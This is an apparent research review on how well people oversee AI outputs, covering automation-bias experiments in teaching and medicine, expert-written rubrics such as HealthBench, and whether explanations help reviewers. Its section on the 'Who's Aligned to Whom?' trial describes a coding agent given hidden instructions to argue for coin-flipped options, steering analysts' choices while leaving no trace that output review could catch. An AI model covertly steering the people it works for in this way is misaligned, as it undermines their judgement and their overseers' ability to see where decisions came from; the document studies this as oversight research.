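Goulas and colleagues emphasize that the remaining error was 22% larger when teachers believed an AI had given the harsh mark. A teacher who left the 5 in place would have been three points off. Teachers who thought a colleague had given it still ended up 1.4 points from the correct mark, and the AI label added only about 0.3 points. Most of the remaining error was therefore not due to the AI label. This supports the reply to Qazi's trial, though in another profession, and suggests that an AI label can make the error somewhat larger.

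The list gave teachers everything they needed to work out the correct mark, so lack of knowledge can't explain their errors. They may have put in too little effort, since the survey involved no real pupil and the reward was a €0.50 donation to charity. The label had a clear effect among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees and those who rated their technological skills highly, and no clear effect among their counterparts. The differences between these groups are uncertain, but they don't support the idea that people who are comfortable with technology make better overseers.

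The paper's explanation is less convincing than its main result. It attributes much of the effect to teachers seeing the harsh AI grader as more competent, but on average teachers rated the human grader as more able in both situations, and they gave those ratings only after marking the exercise.

### A warning based on other models

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up trial that tried to make doctors more suspicious of bad recommendations. It gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three cases contained serious errors. Half of the doctors also saw a "nudge", a cue meant to influence their behaviour without restricting their choices.

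The first part of the nudge gave ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, so that doctors would know roughly how far to trust it. The second rated the recommendation for each case with a number and a red, amber or green light, based on the average rating from three language models of different families. Doctors who saw the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

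The traffic light is the most promising remedy in these experiments because doctors can see which cases need attention instead of having to be more careful with all of them. The trial did not separate the effects of the traffic light and the general accuracy figure, although a general figure did not protect participants in the heart-sound experiment.

The planted errors may have made the light look more reliable than it would be in practice. The researchers put the errors into ChatGPT's recommendations, so the other three models had no particular reason to make the same mistakes. But language models learn from similar material, so some of their natural errors will overlap. If all four models misread a rare disease in the same way, the light will be green and the doctor may look less closely than she would without it. Before introducing such a light, a hospital could count how often it turns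 red for ChatGPT's real mistakes.

### Learning from patients' results

Reviewers may be more likely to notice that an AI is wrong if they can see the outcome of each case. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in two online experiments, with 105 and 118 doctors. The doctors treated 60 fictitious patients with an imaginary syndrome. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The doctors decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

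The labels were unrelated to recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug. At the end, the doctors rated how effective the drug was for each group on a scale from 0 to 100. The correct rating is the difference between the two recovery rates.

| Drug | Patients treated, "highly sensitive" | Patients treated, "less sensitive" | Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | Rated effectiveness, "less sensitive" | Correct rating |
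|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works equally well for all | 89% | 56% | 69.5 | 51 | 50 |
| Works for nobody | 78% | 37% | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The labels influenced both the evidence doctors collected and what they concluded from it. In the first experiment, the average doctor left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, which is too few to tell how such patients fare without the drug.

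A lack of evidence does not fully explain these results. In the second experiment, the average doctor treated about 11 of the "less sensitive" patients and left 19 untreated. That should have been enough to suggest that the drug did little or nothing, yet the average rating was 47. In the first experiment, neither doctors' general attitudes towards AI nor their opinion of this system's reliability significantly affected how often they gave the drug.

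The task was highly artificial. The doctors, who had reported their own profession on a recruitment platform, knew only the patients' labels, and nobody had told them whether the AI had been validated. Vinas and colleagues point out that doctors generally learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. A hospital that wants to know whether a label is any good could compare recovery rates across labels itself, provided that enough patients under each label had gone without the drug. It should not expect doctors to discover how good a label is from their own patients.

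### Correct answers that experts reject

Expert reviewers can also fail by overruling an AI that is right. Playford, Brescacin and colleagues (2026), in *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, gave five cardiologists ultrasound examinations of 200 patients' hearts. An expert panel judged that 100 of the patients had severe aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. Each cardiologist read the examinations twice, at least four weeks apart, with AI assistance for half of them each time.

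The AI flagged all 100 severe cases, so overruling it on these patients could only add errors. The cardiologists recognised 79% of the cases without the AI and 84% with it, an improvement that could be due to chance. Most of the cases they missed were "low-gradient" stenosis, in which the pressure difference across the valve is small despite the severe narrowing. Even with the AI's help, they missed 28% of the low-gradient cases.

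Their caution was more reasonable than the perfect score suggests, because the AI also flagged 18 of 50 patients with only moderate stenosis. Playford and colleagues stress that these patients had signs of heart damage and might benefit from further attention, but a cardiologist deciding whether the stenosis was severe could fairly count them as false alarms. After seeing several, the cardiologist would have had reason to hesitate over the next flag.

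The AI shortened the average reading time from 6.0 to 4.5 minutes. When the researchers excluded one cardiologist who had not improved, the gain in accuracy became statistically significant. That result deserves little weight because they decided on the exclusion after seeing the data. Echo IQ, the company behind the software, employs some of the researchers.

*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* reports a similar problem among doctors examining the oesophagus for changes that can lead to cancer. In 16% of cases, they disregarded a correct AI suggestion and reached the wrong diagnosis. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct first diagnosis that matched the AI's, and less likely to correct a wrong one when the AI's was right. Both differences were only just statistically significant.

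### Experts and non-experts on the same task

Several researchers have compared doctors with different amounts of experience. In the review by Jackson and colleagues, AI assistance improved the performance of experts and non-experts by a similar amount in nine studies, non-experts gained more in six, and experts gained more in two. Experts usually have less room to improve, so a smaller gain does not mean they are worse reviewers. Their response to wrong advice is more informative, and in two studies experts were less likely to follow it.

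Two experiments indicate how much wrong AI suggestions affect radiologists' judgments. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine radiologists looked for bulging arteries in brain scans, and the AI sometimes marked a harmless structure as suspicious.

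| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, suggestion right | Mammograms rated correctly, suggestion wrong | Harmless brain scans rated unremarkable, no AI | Harmless brain scans rated unremarkable, AI raises false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% | 63% | 23% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% | 60% | 47% |
| Great | 82% | 46% | 63% | 63% |

Experience helped in both experiments. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists rated more than twice as many mammograms correctly as the least experienced, but they still got more than half wrong. When the suggestion was right, the groups did almost equally well, so a comparison based only on correct suggestions would have missed the main advantage of hiring an expert. The very experienced brain-scan readers were not swayed at all, but that result is based on only 30 readings.

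Experience probably helps most when it gives the reviewer independent grounds to disagree. A veteran radiologist has seen thousands of mammograms, but no doctor in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues had treated the imaginary syndrome. Those doctors showed the same pattern as the anonymous internet users in *The combined effect of patient classification systems and availability of resources*, which used an earlier version of the task. The comparison is indirect because only the doctors were told that the labels came from an AI.

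Expertise may also make people less willing to accept good advice. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) compared non-experts on a task about art with professionals on a task about skin disease. When the AI gave misleading advice, the non-experts' accuracy fell by 17 percentage points and the professionals' by 7. The professionals kept a correct first answer in 85% of such cases, compared with 67% for the non-experts. But when the professionals started with a wrong answer and the AI was right, they switched to the correct one only 10% of the time, compared with 31% for the non-experts. The tasks were different, so expertise may not be the reason for the gap.

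None of these experiments compares a domain expert with someone outside the field on the same real task. Even the less experienced readers were clinicians and knew far more about medicine than the office clerk may know about leave policy. The radiology results make it likely that a leave specialist would catch more of the assistant's mistakes than the clerk would, but they don't show how many more. They also give no reason to expect her to catch nearly all of them.

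### From planted errors to daily work

These experiments can show that wrong advice caused a decline, but the detection rates they measure do not apply directly to a hospital or an office. In Qazi's trials, three of six recommendations were wrong, and in the mammogram study, 12 of the last 40 were. Someone reviewing a system that is wrong once in 100 cases would go much longer without seeing a mistake, and might be paying less attention when one appeared.

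Other differences could make reviewers more successful in practice. A doctor can examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague, and she knows that a mistake could harm the patient. She may also learn over months which cases a system handles badly. Participants in an experiment use an unfamiliar system for about an hour and usually have little at stake. The laboratory rates could therefore be higher or lower than the rates in practice.

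Most of the experiments also present a single finished answer, whereas the analysts in Anthropic's experiment used an agent to investigate a question. Apart from the trials with teachers, they provide little evidence about professions outside medicine. A company that wants to know what share of errors its leave specialist catches would have to plant errors in the drafts she checks, about as often as real ones occur. If one draft in 100 is wrong, planting 100 errors at that rate would take 10,000 drafts.

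## Controlled experiments and measurements: experts setting the criteria

A reviewer can catch mistakes, but many professional questions have several defensible answers, none of which is a mistake, and the best one depends on what the organisation wants. If the organisation has not decided what it wants in advance, whoever does the work, possibly an AI agent, will decide it.

### An undefined goal and a coin flip

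In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin studied such decisions with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what effect something had. The 86% figure that Anthropic published in October 2026 comes from this trial.

The analysts worked for a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advisory service, which about 40% of its members had joined. The board wanted to extend the service to all farms if it raised productivity by about 3 to 4%, and to end it otherwise, but had not defined "productivity".

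That omission could determine the result. If the advice leads farmers to spend 4% more and harvest 5% more, yield per hectare rises by 5%, which is above the board's threshold, but yield per dollar spent rises by only about 1%. How farms are weighted can matter as much. Small farms might make up 80% of the members but grow 20% of the crop. If they gain 5% and large farms gain 1%, the average farm gains 4.2%, but the cooperative's total output grows by 1.8%.

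Each analyst had to make four such decisions before recommending anything. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) reproduces the options, and *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (凤凰网, 2026), a detailed account on a Chinese news site, gives the results for each.

| Decision | Options | Analysts who chose the option their agent favoured |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
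| How to weight farms | All farms equally, or by how much they produce | 90% |
| How to compare farms | Changes over time at enrolled and other farms, or a direct comparison with statistical adjustment | 82% |
| Which farms to cover | Enrolled farms only, or all members | 81% |

The analysts used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A virtual coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each decision. Hidden instructions told it to raise the matter and make the best honest case for that option. They forbade it to lie, invent data or hide unfavourable results, but let it change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

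If the agent had no influence, analysts would have agreed with it about half the time, because the coin had no connection with their own views. They agreed 86% of the time, so they chose an option in 86% of cases when the agent favoured it and in 14% when it favoured the alternative. The difference of 72 percentage points is the paper's main estimate of the effect, with a 95% confidence interval from 60 to 83.

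The agent's direct influence on the final recommendation was weaker. When it favoured extending the service, 54% of the analysts recommended an extension, compared with 36% when it favoured ending the service. The paper's estimated difference of 17 points was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). By that stage the analysts had an estimate to compare with the board's threshold, so they had less left to decide.

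But the earlier decisions had largely produced that estimate. In an exploratory analysis, Herdagdelen and colleagues used only the four coin flips to predict whether an analyst would recommend extending or ending the service. Their predictions were right 82% of the time, compared with 61% for always predicting the more common recommendation. An agent can therefore strongly influence a conclusion without arguing for it.

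### Analysts who already had an opinion

Many analysts may have followed the agent because they had no view of their own. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), in 77% of decisions the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

In 38 cases, however, the analyst had expressed a preference first. Analysts then switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed and 6% when it agreed. One analyst had spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a detailed plan. When the agent objected to two of his choices, he accepted its recommendation in a one-line reply.

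Thirty-eight cases are too few for precise rates, but the difference of more than 50 points was highly significant. Changing one's mind after a good argument is reasonable, but there was an equally good argument for the other option, and the agent seldom explained why a competent analyst might prefer it.

Earlier experiments gave mixed results on whether people should form their own judgement before seeing an AI's answer. The analysts' behaviour suggests that even a considered first judgement gives limited protection when the AI can argue back and neither the analyst nor the AI can be proved wrong.

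A second Chinese news item, 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), reports that research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably change how far analysts followed the agent. With 50 participants, the trial could have been too small to detect a moderate difference between experienced and inexperienced analysts.

### Explanations that leave out the agent

Afterwards, the analysts had to explain each choice without access to their conversations with the agent. They remembered most of their decisions accurately. But 77% of the analysts repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Just over half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

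The analysts were not necessarily hiding anything. They were asked why they had chosen an option, and someone convinced by an argument will naturally give that argument. But a board reading their explanations could not have told how they came to their choices. It could not have relied on their confidence either, because on a scale from 0 to 100, those who followed the agent on all four decisions averaged 71, and those who departed from it at least once averaged 73.

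Output review would not have revealed the influence either. KIberblick points out that a review that looks only for errors finds nothing, because neither option is an error. The detection rate is undefined when no output is wrong. The parental-leave assistant could have the same problem if employees asked it whether to use their vacation days before the leave or save them for afterwards. Both can be sensible, so a clerk who checks the drafts against company policy would approve either answer, and the model's habitual preference could influence when a whole workforce takes its vacation.

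Models do have such preferences. When the researchers ran the agent without assigning it a side, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. 凤凰网 reports the researchers' warning that teams using the same model could reach a false consensus. Foss had a similar fear about departments within one company.

### What the agent improved

Another 11 analysts did the task without AI. Assessors who did not know which group had produced each report found serious errors of method or programming in six of their 11 reports and in three of the 50 produced with the agent. The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 minutes with it.

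The difference in errors is too large to attribute easily to chance. But according to 凤凰网, these 11 people chose to work without AI, so they may have differed from the others in skill or habits. The comparison makes it plausible that the agent prevented errors, but it doesn't establish how many. It still gives a company a reason to look for a remedy other than removing the agent.

The trial has other limits. The analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and an agronomist might have had firmer views about yield. Nearly a third had worked in analysis for two years or less. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. Because they had told the agent to take sides, the 86% measures how far analysts follow an agent that argues for something, rather than an agent in ordinary work.

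### Would a clearer brief have helped?

The trial supports an argument for EITL but did not test it. Three of the four decisions depended largely on what the board wanted to know. If it cared about the cooperative's total output, it could have asked for a weighting by production. If it was considering offering the service to everyone, it could have asked about all members. Someone who knew both farming and the cooperative could have put these choices into the specification before any analyst or agent started work. The fourth decision, the method of comparison, would have required a statistician.

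If the brief had included a definition, an analyst could have checked the agent's proposal against it. If the board had asked for yield per unit of cost, for example, a reviewer could have noticed that a report on yield per hectare was wrong. Settling the intent in advance therefore lets reviewers answer some questions that would otherwise require judgement by checking the output.

It might not work completely. The analyst with the 40-minute plan had also written down his intentions, and he gave up two of them as soon as the agent objected. A board's instruction should carry more weight than an analyst's own plan because the analyst isn't entitled to change it, but the agent might still persuade him that the board had overlooked something. Any definition also leaves smaller questions open, such as whether "operating cost" includes the unpaid work of a farmer's family.

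The influence could also come earlier. If the board asked an AI model to draft the definition, the model's usual preference might go straight into the specification, and everyone working from it would treat that preference as the client's wish. Like analysts, experts who write criteria with AI help need to ask for the best case for each option.

In a simple, direct test, researchers could give half of the analysts the vague brief and the rest a brief with the terms defined, keep the coin flips, and compare how far the agent's preferences moved the final estimates in each group.

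### How experts' criteria become a score

Experts who define what a good output looks like usually use a rubric to apply their standards to thousands of outputs. An expert reads a question, lists what a good answer should contain and what it must not contain, and assigns points to each item, with negative points for harmful content. A grader, usually another AI model, then decides whether the answer meets each criterion. The score is the sum of the points earned divided by the highest possible positive total.

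The leave specialists might write the following rubric for the employee who asks whether her unused vacation days lapse.

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the days carry over | +10 | Yes | Yes |
| Gives the date by which she must use them | +5 | No | Yes |
| Links to the relevant paragraph of the policy | +3 | Yes | Yes |
| Says anywhere that the days lapse at the end of the year | −10 | No | Yes |
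| **Score** | out of 18 | 13 (72%) | 8 (44%) |

Answer B contradicts itself and could make her lose the vacation days, yet it gets almost half marks. An average over many answers would not distinguish it from answers that are merely incomplete. The specialists could increase the penalty, or fail any answer that doesn't meet the last criterion. People who know the consequences should decide how much a dangerous statement counts against an otherwise helpful answer, because the grader cannot work that out from the list.

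Developers use rubric scores to compare models or versions of a system, and as rewards in training, where the model learns to produce answers that earn more points. Mistakes in the rubric do more damage in training. If the experts forget to penalise unnecessary length, an evaluation will overrate long answers slightly, but training may teach the model to mention everything that might earn a point.

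### Physicians as authors of a test

OpenAI's HealthBench, which Arora, Wei and colleagues published in May 2025, is the best-known rubric-based test in medicine. It contains 5,000 health conversations, for which 262 physicians who had practised across 60 countries wrote 48,562 different criteria. Most criteria apply to only one conversation, because a parent asking about a child's fever needs very different information from a nurse asking about a drug interaction.

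GPT-4.1, a language model, grades the answers. To check its grading, Arora and colleagues had physicians judge whether answers met 34 broader criteria, and compared the model's judgments with theirs. In five of seven subject areas, the model's judgments matched the physicians' better than the average physician's matched those of other physicians.

This result is reassuring about the grader but raises concerns about the standard. Physicians who read the same answer and the same written criterion disagreed often enough that a model agreed with them better than they agreed with one another. Even written criteria need interpretation. For example, physicians could disagree about whether telling a patient to "see a doctor if it gets worse" meets a criterion that requires clear advice on when to seek help.

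HealthBench also shows that experts can have a narrow role even in a very large exercise. The physicians defined good answers to particular conversations, which is different from deciding whether a chatbot should give medical advice to the public.

### Clinicians and sensitive conversations

OpenAI gave clinicians a larger part in shaping a system's behaviour when it revised how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) describes the company's work with more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary-care doctors. These clinicians wrote ideal answers, analysed and rated the system's responses, and advised on how it should behave. The work covered psychosis and mania, self-harm and suicide, and emotional reliance on AI.

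Psychiatrists and psychologists then compared more than 1,800 responses from the updated GPT-5 and earlier models. They found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable responses from the new model than from GPT-4o, depending on the subject. That is a substantial improvement by the clinicians' standards, but it doesn't isolate their contribution, because GPT-5 was also a newer and more capable model. To measure the effect of the clinicians' work, OpenAI would have had to compare versions of the same model trained with and without it. The percentages are also relative, so a fall of 50% could mean that undesirable responses dropped from 40 in 100 to 20, or from four to two.

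The clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of responses, so about one response in four was acceptable to one clinician and undesirable to another. Some of this agreement could be chance. Two clinicians who each rejected half of the responses at random would agree 50% of the time, and if each rejected one in five, they would agree 68% of the time. An agreement rate of 74% would be fair if chance alone produced 50%, but poor if it produced 68%.

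Disagreement of this size limits what expert criteria can guarantee. When clinicians disagree about a response, no version of the system can satisfy them all, so a company must either choose whose view to follow or accept a range of responses. The limit matters less for gross failures, because clinicians who disagree about how soon to mention a crisis line may all reject a response that encourages a delusion.

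### Does it matter who applies the criteria?

Expert criteria lose much of their value if the grader's preferences differ from the experts'. *Who Prefers Structured Reasoning?* studies this problem using syntheses of documents in machine learning, hand surgery and defence policy. One system wrote each synthesis in a single step, while the other followed a series of structured prompts that made it look for hidden assumptions, missing evidence and counterarguments.

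AI judges consistently preferred the structured version. Its advantage was about 16% to 32% with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, 9% to 25% with GPT-5.2, and 8% to 27% with GLM-5. Four experts in the fields, who did not know which system had written what, were split.

Four people are too few to settle which system was better. The agreement of three AI judges was not strong evidence either, because they may share a bias toward text that looks methodical. Developers who had relied on the judges alone would have reported a large improvement that some of the intended readers could not see.

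The experiment concerns who does the judging, so it doesn't show whether experts write better rubrics than other people or machines do. A company could test this for the leave assistant by having a specialist, a clerk and a language model each write criteria for the same 50 questions. Other specialists would mark the answers without a rubric, and the company could check whose criteria produced marks closest to theirs. The test would slightly favour the specialist, since she shares her colleagues' blind spots as well as their knowledge.

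### Criteria that change as people see outputs

Using a rubric assumes that experts know what they want before they see what the system produces, which *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) questions. The paper introduces EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria for judging a language model's outputs. The user marks a sample of outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen then selects the automatic checks that best match those marks.

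Shankar and colleagues studied nine industry practitioners who set criteria for marking AI outputs. The practitioners needed criteria to mark the outputs, but they discovered their criteria by marking. When they met an unexpected fault, some added a criterion or reinterpreted an existing one, which could make their earlier marks inconsistent with their later ones. Shankar and colleagues called this "criteria drift" and concluded that some criteria depend on the outputs people happen to have seen, so nobody could write them all in advance.

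A study of nine people using one tool cannot show how common the problem is, but people who have marked a pile of essays will recognize how it arises. The problem is another reason for the repeated rounds of testing in the Expert Validation Framework.

### Scientists who rated the same idea twice

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, measured how stable experts' judgements are. They asked 63 researchers at Duke University, a third of them faculty members, to rate research ideas in their own fields twice, typically about three weeks apart. Each time, each participant rated six AI-generated ideas and one human-written idea from a recent paper. The human-written idea was the same both times, but participants had not been told it would be repeated.

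Participants gave each idea an overall mark from 0 to 10 and rated it on eight criteria, such as originality, clarity and ease of implementation. Each participant's two ratings of the repeated idea were only moderately consistent. The overall mark had a reliability of 0.59, where 1 means perfect consistency. Agreement was higher for originality (0.60) than for clarity (0.28).

Zhang and colleagues calculate that one person's overall mark would have to change by about 4.4 points before we could be confident that their opinion had changed. A smaller change, such as from 5 to 8, could be ordinary variation.

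Averaging many marks reduces the error, but slowly. Suppose the leave specialists' marks varied as much as the scientists', with a typical error of about 1.6 points. If they marked 100 answers from the old version of the assistant and 100 from the new one, the difference between the two averages would have a margin of error of about 0.4 points from this variation alone, so an apparent improvement of 0.3 points could easily be noise.

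The scientists' priorities were steadier than their marks. Zhang and colleagues estimated how much each criterion contributed to the overall mark and found no significant change between the two occasions. This does not necessarily contradict the idea of criteria drift, because the two studies allowed for different kinds of change. EvalGen's users could add and redefine criteria as they went along, while the scientists had eight fixed criteria and no way to report new ones.

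### The gain that disappeared

Between the two occasions, Zhang and colleagues adjusted an AI evaluator to match the scientists' first ratings. It became much better at predicting ratings they had withheld from it. They then had it choose six ideas for each scientist from the same pool of 100. If the scientists' standards were fixed, the new selection should have pleased them more.

Zhang and colleagues found no significant improvement in the newly selected ideas. These scored 0.29 points higher on average than the first selection, but the score for the unchanged human-written idea had also risen, by 0.44 points. After subtracting each scientist's change on that idea, the researchers found a small, non-significant decline of 0.16 points.

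| Change in average overall mark (0–10) | Points |
|---|---|
| AI ideas, second selection compared with first | +0.29 |
| Unchanged human-written idea | +0.44 |
| AI ideas after subtracting the change in the unchanged idea | −0.16 |

On average, nearly three of the six ideas appeared in both selections, which would have reduced any measured gain. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with only the ideas that differed. The raw improvement was larger, at 0.57 points, but the corrected improvement was only 0.12, which was also not significant.

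The result is a good reason not to trust a before-and-after comparison, but it is weaker evidence that the scientists' standards rose. The increase of 0.44 points could be due to chance, since its confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to one point. The corrected result is similarly imprecise and is compatible with a real gain of nearly half a point.

The correction may also subtract too much. The scientists had already seen the human-written idea, and people may rate an idea more favorably once it is familiar. Many of the AI ideas in the second selection were new to them and would not have benefited from familiarity. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out this effect, and they recommend repeating more than one idea.

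A company can apply the same method to its own system with little extra work. When the leave specialists mark answers from a new version, the company can mix in some answers they marked last time, without saying which. If the marks for the old answers have risen as much as the average for the new version, the assistant has probably not improved. If the marks for the old answers have fallen, a new version with an unchanged average may be an improvement.

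Drift in the specialists' standards can be an improvement. They may have learned from employees' complaints that an answer about carrying over days is useless without the deadline for using them. Freezing the rubric would then preserve a mistake. Instead, they can adopt the stricter standard and re-mark a sample of the old answers, so that both versions of the assistant are judged by the same standard.

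## Controlled experiments: whether explanations help oversight

Experiments give limited support to the idea that explanations help reviewers judge whether an AI system's answers are right. Regulators have hoped that explanations would help clinicians notice a model's mistakes, and advocates of EITL count explainability among its benefits. Explanations often make people more willing to accept an answer, but they make people better at rejecting wrong answers only under certain conditions.

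### What people mean by an explanation

An explanation may be a reason given for a single output. For example, a program that reads X-rays might colour the parts of the image that influenced its prediction, and a language model can write a paragraph justifying its answer. These explanations may not match what determined the output. The language model's paragraph is also generated text, so it can be wrong like anything else the model writes.

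Another option is to use an interpretable model, one simple enough for people to follow the whole calculation. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for such models in 2019. She argued that an explanation that matched a complex model in every case would be equivalent to it, so nobody would need the complex model. A simpler explanation must therefore misdescribe the model in some cases, and its readers cannot tell which ones.

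Rudin also disputed the belief that simple models are less accurate. In one of her examples, a short set of rules predicts rearrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. These rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use. Tse and colleagues, in their "white box" proposal, also prefer models that people can read.

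Her argument works best for data that already consist of meaningful facts, such as age and prior offences. Nobody can write a short set of rules that answers any employee's question in fluent prose, but the company could use a readable model for part of the parental-leave assistant's work. The leave specialists could put the carry-over rules in a table, and the language model would only choose the row and phrase the reply. The specialists might still misread the policy, but anyone who opened the table could see the mistake.

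A company can also offer a record of how it specified and tested the system, which provides transparency but not explainability. Much of the information that Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires in a system's instructions is of this kind. Expert-in-the-loop oversight produces such a record with little extra work if the experts keep notes, and a clerk can learn from it which kinds of answer to be suspicious of.

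### A wrong answer with a good reason

Suppose the assistant tells an employee that her unused vacation days lapse on 31 December because paragraph 12 of the leave policy requires staff to use their days within the calendar year. The assistant has quoted paragraph 12 correctly, but it did not retrieve paragraph 31, which contains the exception for parental leave.

A clerk who vaguely remembered that new parents keep their vacation days might have searched the policy if the draft had come without a reason. Because the reason cites paragraph 12, she opens that paragraph, finds the sentence and releases the draft, more confident in a wrong answer than before she checked. To catch the mistake, she would have had to suspect that another paragraph applied, which means already knowing part of the right answer.

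Even someone who knows a source well can be fooled by an AI summary of it. In *Explainable AI Reloaded*, Ehsan and Riedl (2024) describe asking ChatGPT to summarise one of their own papers. The paper's framework had two dimensions, social and technical. ChatGPT's summary added a third, cultural, and Ehsan almost missed it because it was so plausible.

A persuasive explanation can still reduce the total number of errors after review. If it makes both right and wrong answers more convincing, the reviewer catches fewer wrong answers (a lower *d*) but also changes fewer right answers to wrong ones (a lower *f*). The table uses invented rates to show the result for 1,000 answers.

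| Assistant's error rate | Wrong after review, no explanation (*d* = 60%, *f* = 1%) | Wrong after review, persuasive explanation (*d* = 45%, *f* = 0.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 30 | about 32 |
| 1% | about 14 | about 10 |

With the more accurate assistant, employees benefit because the clerk interferes less with its right answers, but she has also become worse at catching its wrong ones. An experiment that reports only overall accuracy cannot distinguish this effect from better oversight.

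Some studies cannot detect whether explanations lead people to accept incorrect AI advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) tested only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, so anything that made people agree with the AI would also make them more accurate.

In *Deciphering Diagnoses*, an early study of explanations from language models, Umerenkov, Zubkova and Nesterov (2023) had three experienced doctors judge whether patients' complaints fitted particular diagnoses. The doctors agreed with the diagnoses significantly more often when they saw a model's explanation, but they also identified potential errors in 5% to 30% of the model's outputs. Three doctors are too few to establish how large the effect is.

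### Explanations from a biased model

The best-known test of whether explanations protect clinicians from a faulty model appeared in *JAMA* in 2023. Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians nine written cases of patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure and asked whether the patients had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states, according to The Hospitalist. The researchers randomly assigned 226 to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone.

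According to a summary of *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), clinicians who saw an ordinary model's predictions with explanations were 4.4 percentage points more accurate than at baseline. When the researchers substituted a systematically biased model, accuracy fell 11.3 points below baseline, and explanations did not prevent this drop.

The explanations in this study were based on images. In principle, a clinician could have seen that the model was relying on an irrelevant part of an X-ray and rejected its prediction. But she would have had to know how to read the explanation, notice the problem and trust her own judgment over the model's prediction.

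Later research on image explanations has also been discouraging. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone and 87.7% of the time with an AI's prediction. When they also saw which parts of the image had influenced the prediction, they were right 88.5% of the time, but this further gain could be due to chance.

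The review rated only eight studies, about 16% of the total, as having a low risk of bias. One of these found that one type of explanation improved understanding, trust and satisfaction, but its 118 participants were not experts. Another surveyed 97 clinicians, who reported high trust. Trust is a poor measure of oversight, because a reviewer may trust an explanation that misleads her.

Written explanations can have the same weakness outside medicine. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* reports an experiment in which 228 experienced evaluators assessed nearly 50 entries to an innovation challenge at MIT. Some worked without AI, some received a recommendation to pass or reject each entry, and some received the recommendation with a written explanation. The explanation made the recommendation more persuasive but didn't make decisions more accurate. The researchers measured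 accuracy against the verdicts of four human experts, which are a less certain standard than a confirmed diagnosis.

### Radiologists and three formats

Some formats of explanation may work better than others. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* with 101 US radiologists, who had nearly 14 years of medical experience on average. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases, using a short description and at least one scan for each, and typed their diagnoses instead of choosing from a list.

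The researchers randomly assigned participants to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. One group saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Another saw the five most likely diagnoses in order, each with a short justification. The third saw step-by-step reasoning that led to a single diagnosis. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes.

| What radiologists saw | Cases GPT-4 got right | Radiologists' gain over working without AI (95% confidence interval) | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
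|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% |
| List of five diagnoses | 65% counting the top diagnosis, 80% counting all five | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

The step-by-step group did best, and its 7.2-point lead over the diagnosis-only group was statistically significant. But it also received better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 15 when it did not. One extra correct diagnosis could raise a group's accuracy by up to five points, so the better advice might account for much of the lead.

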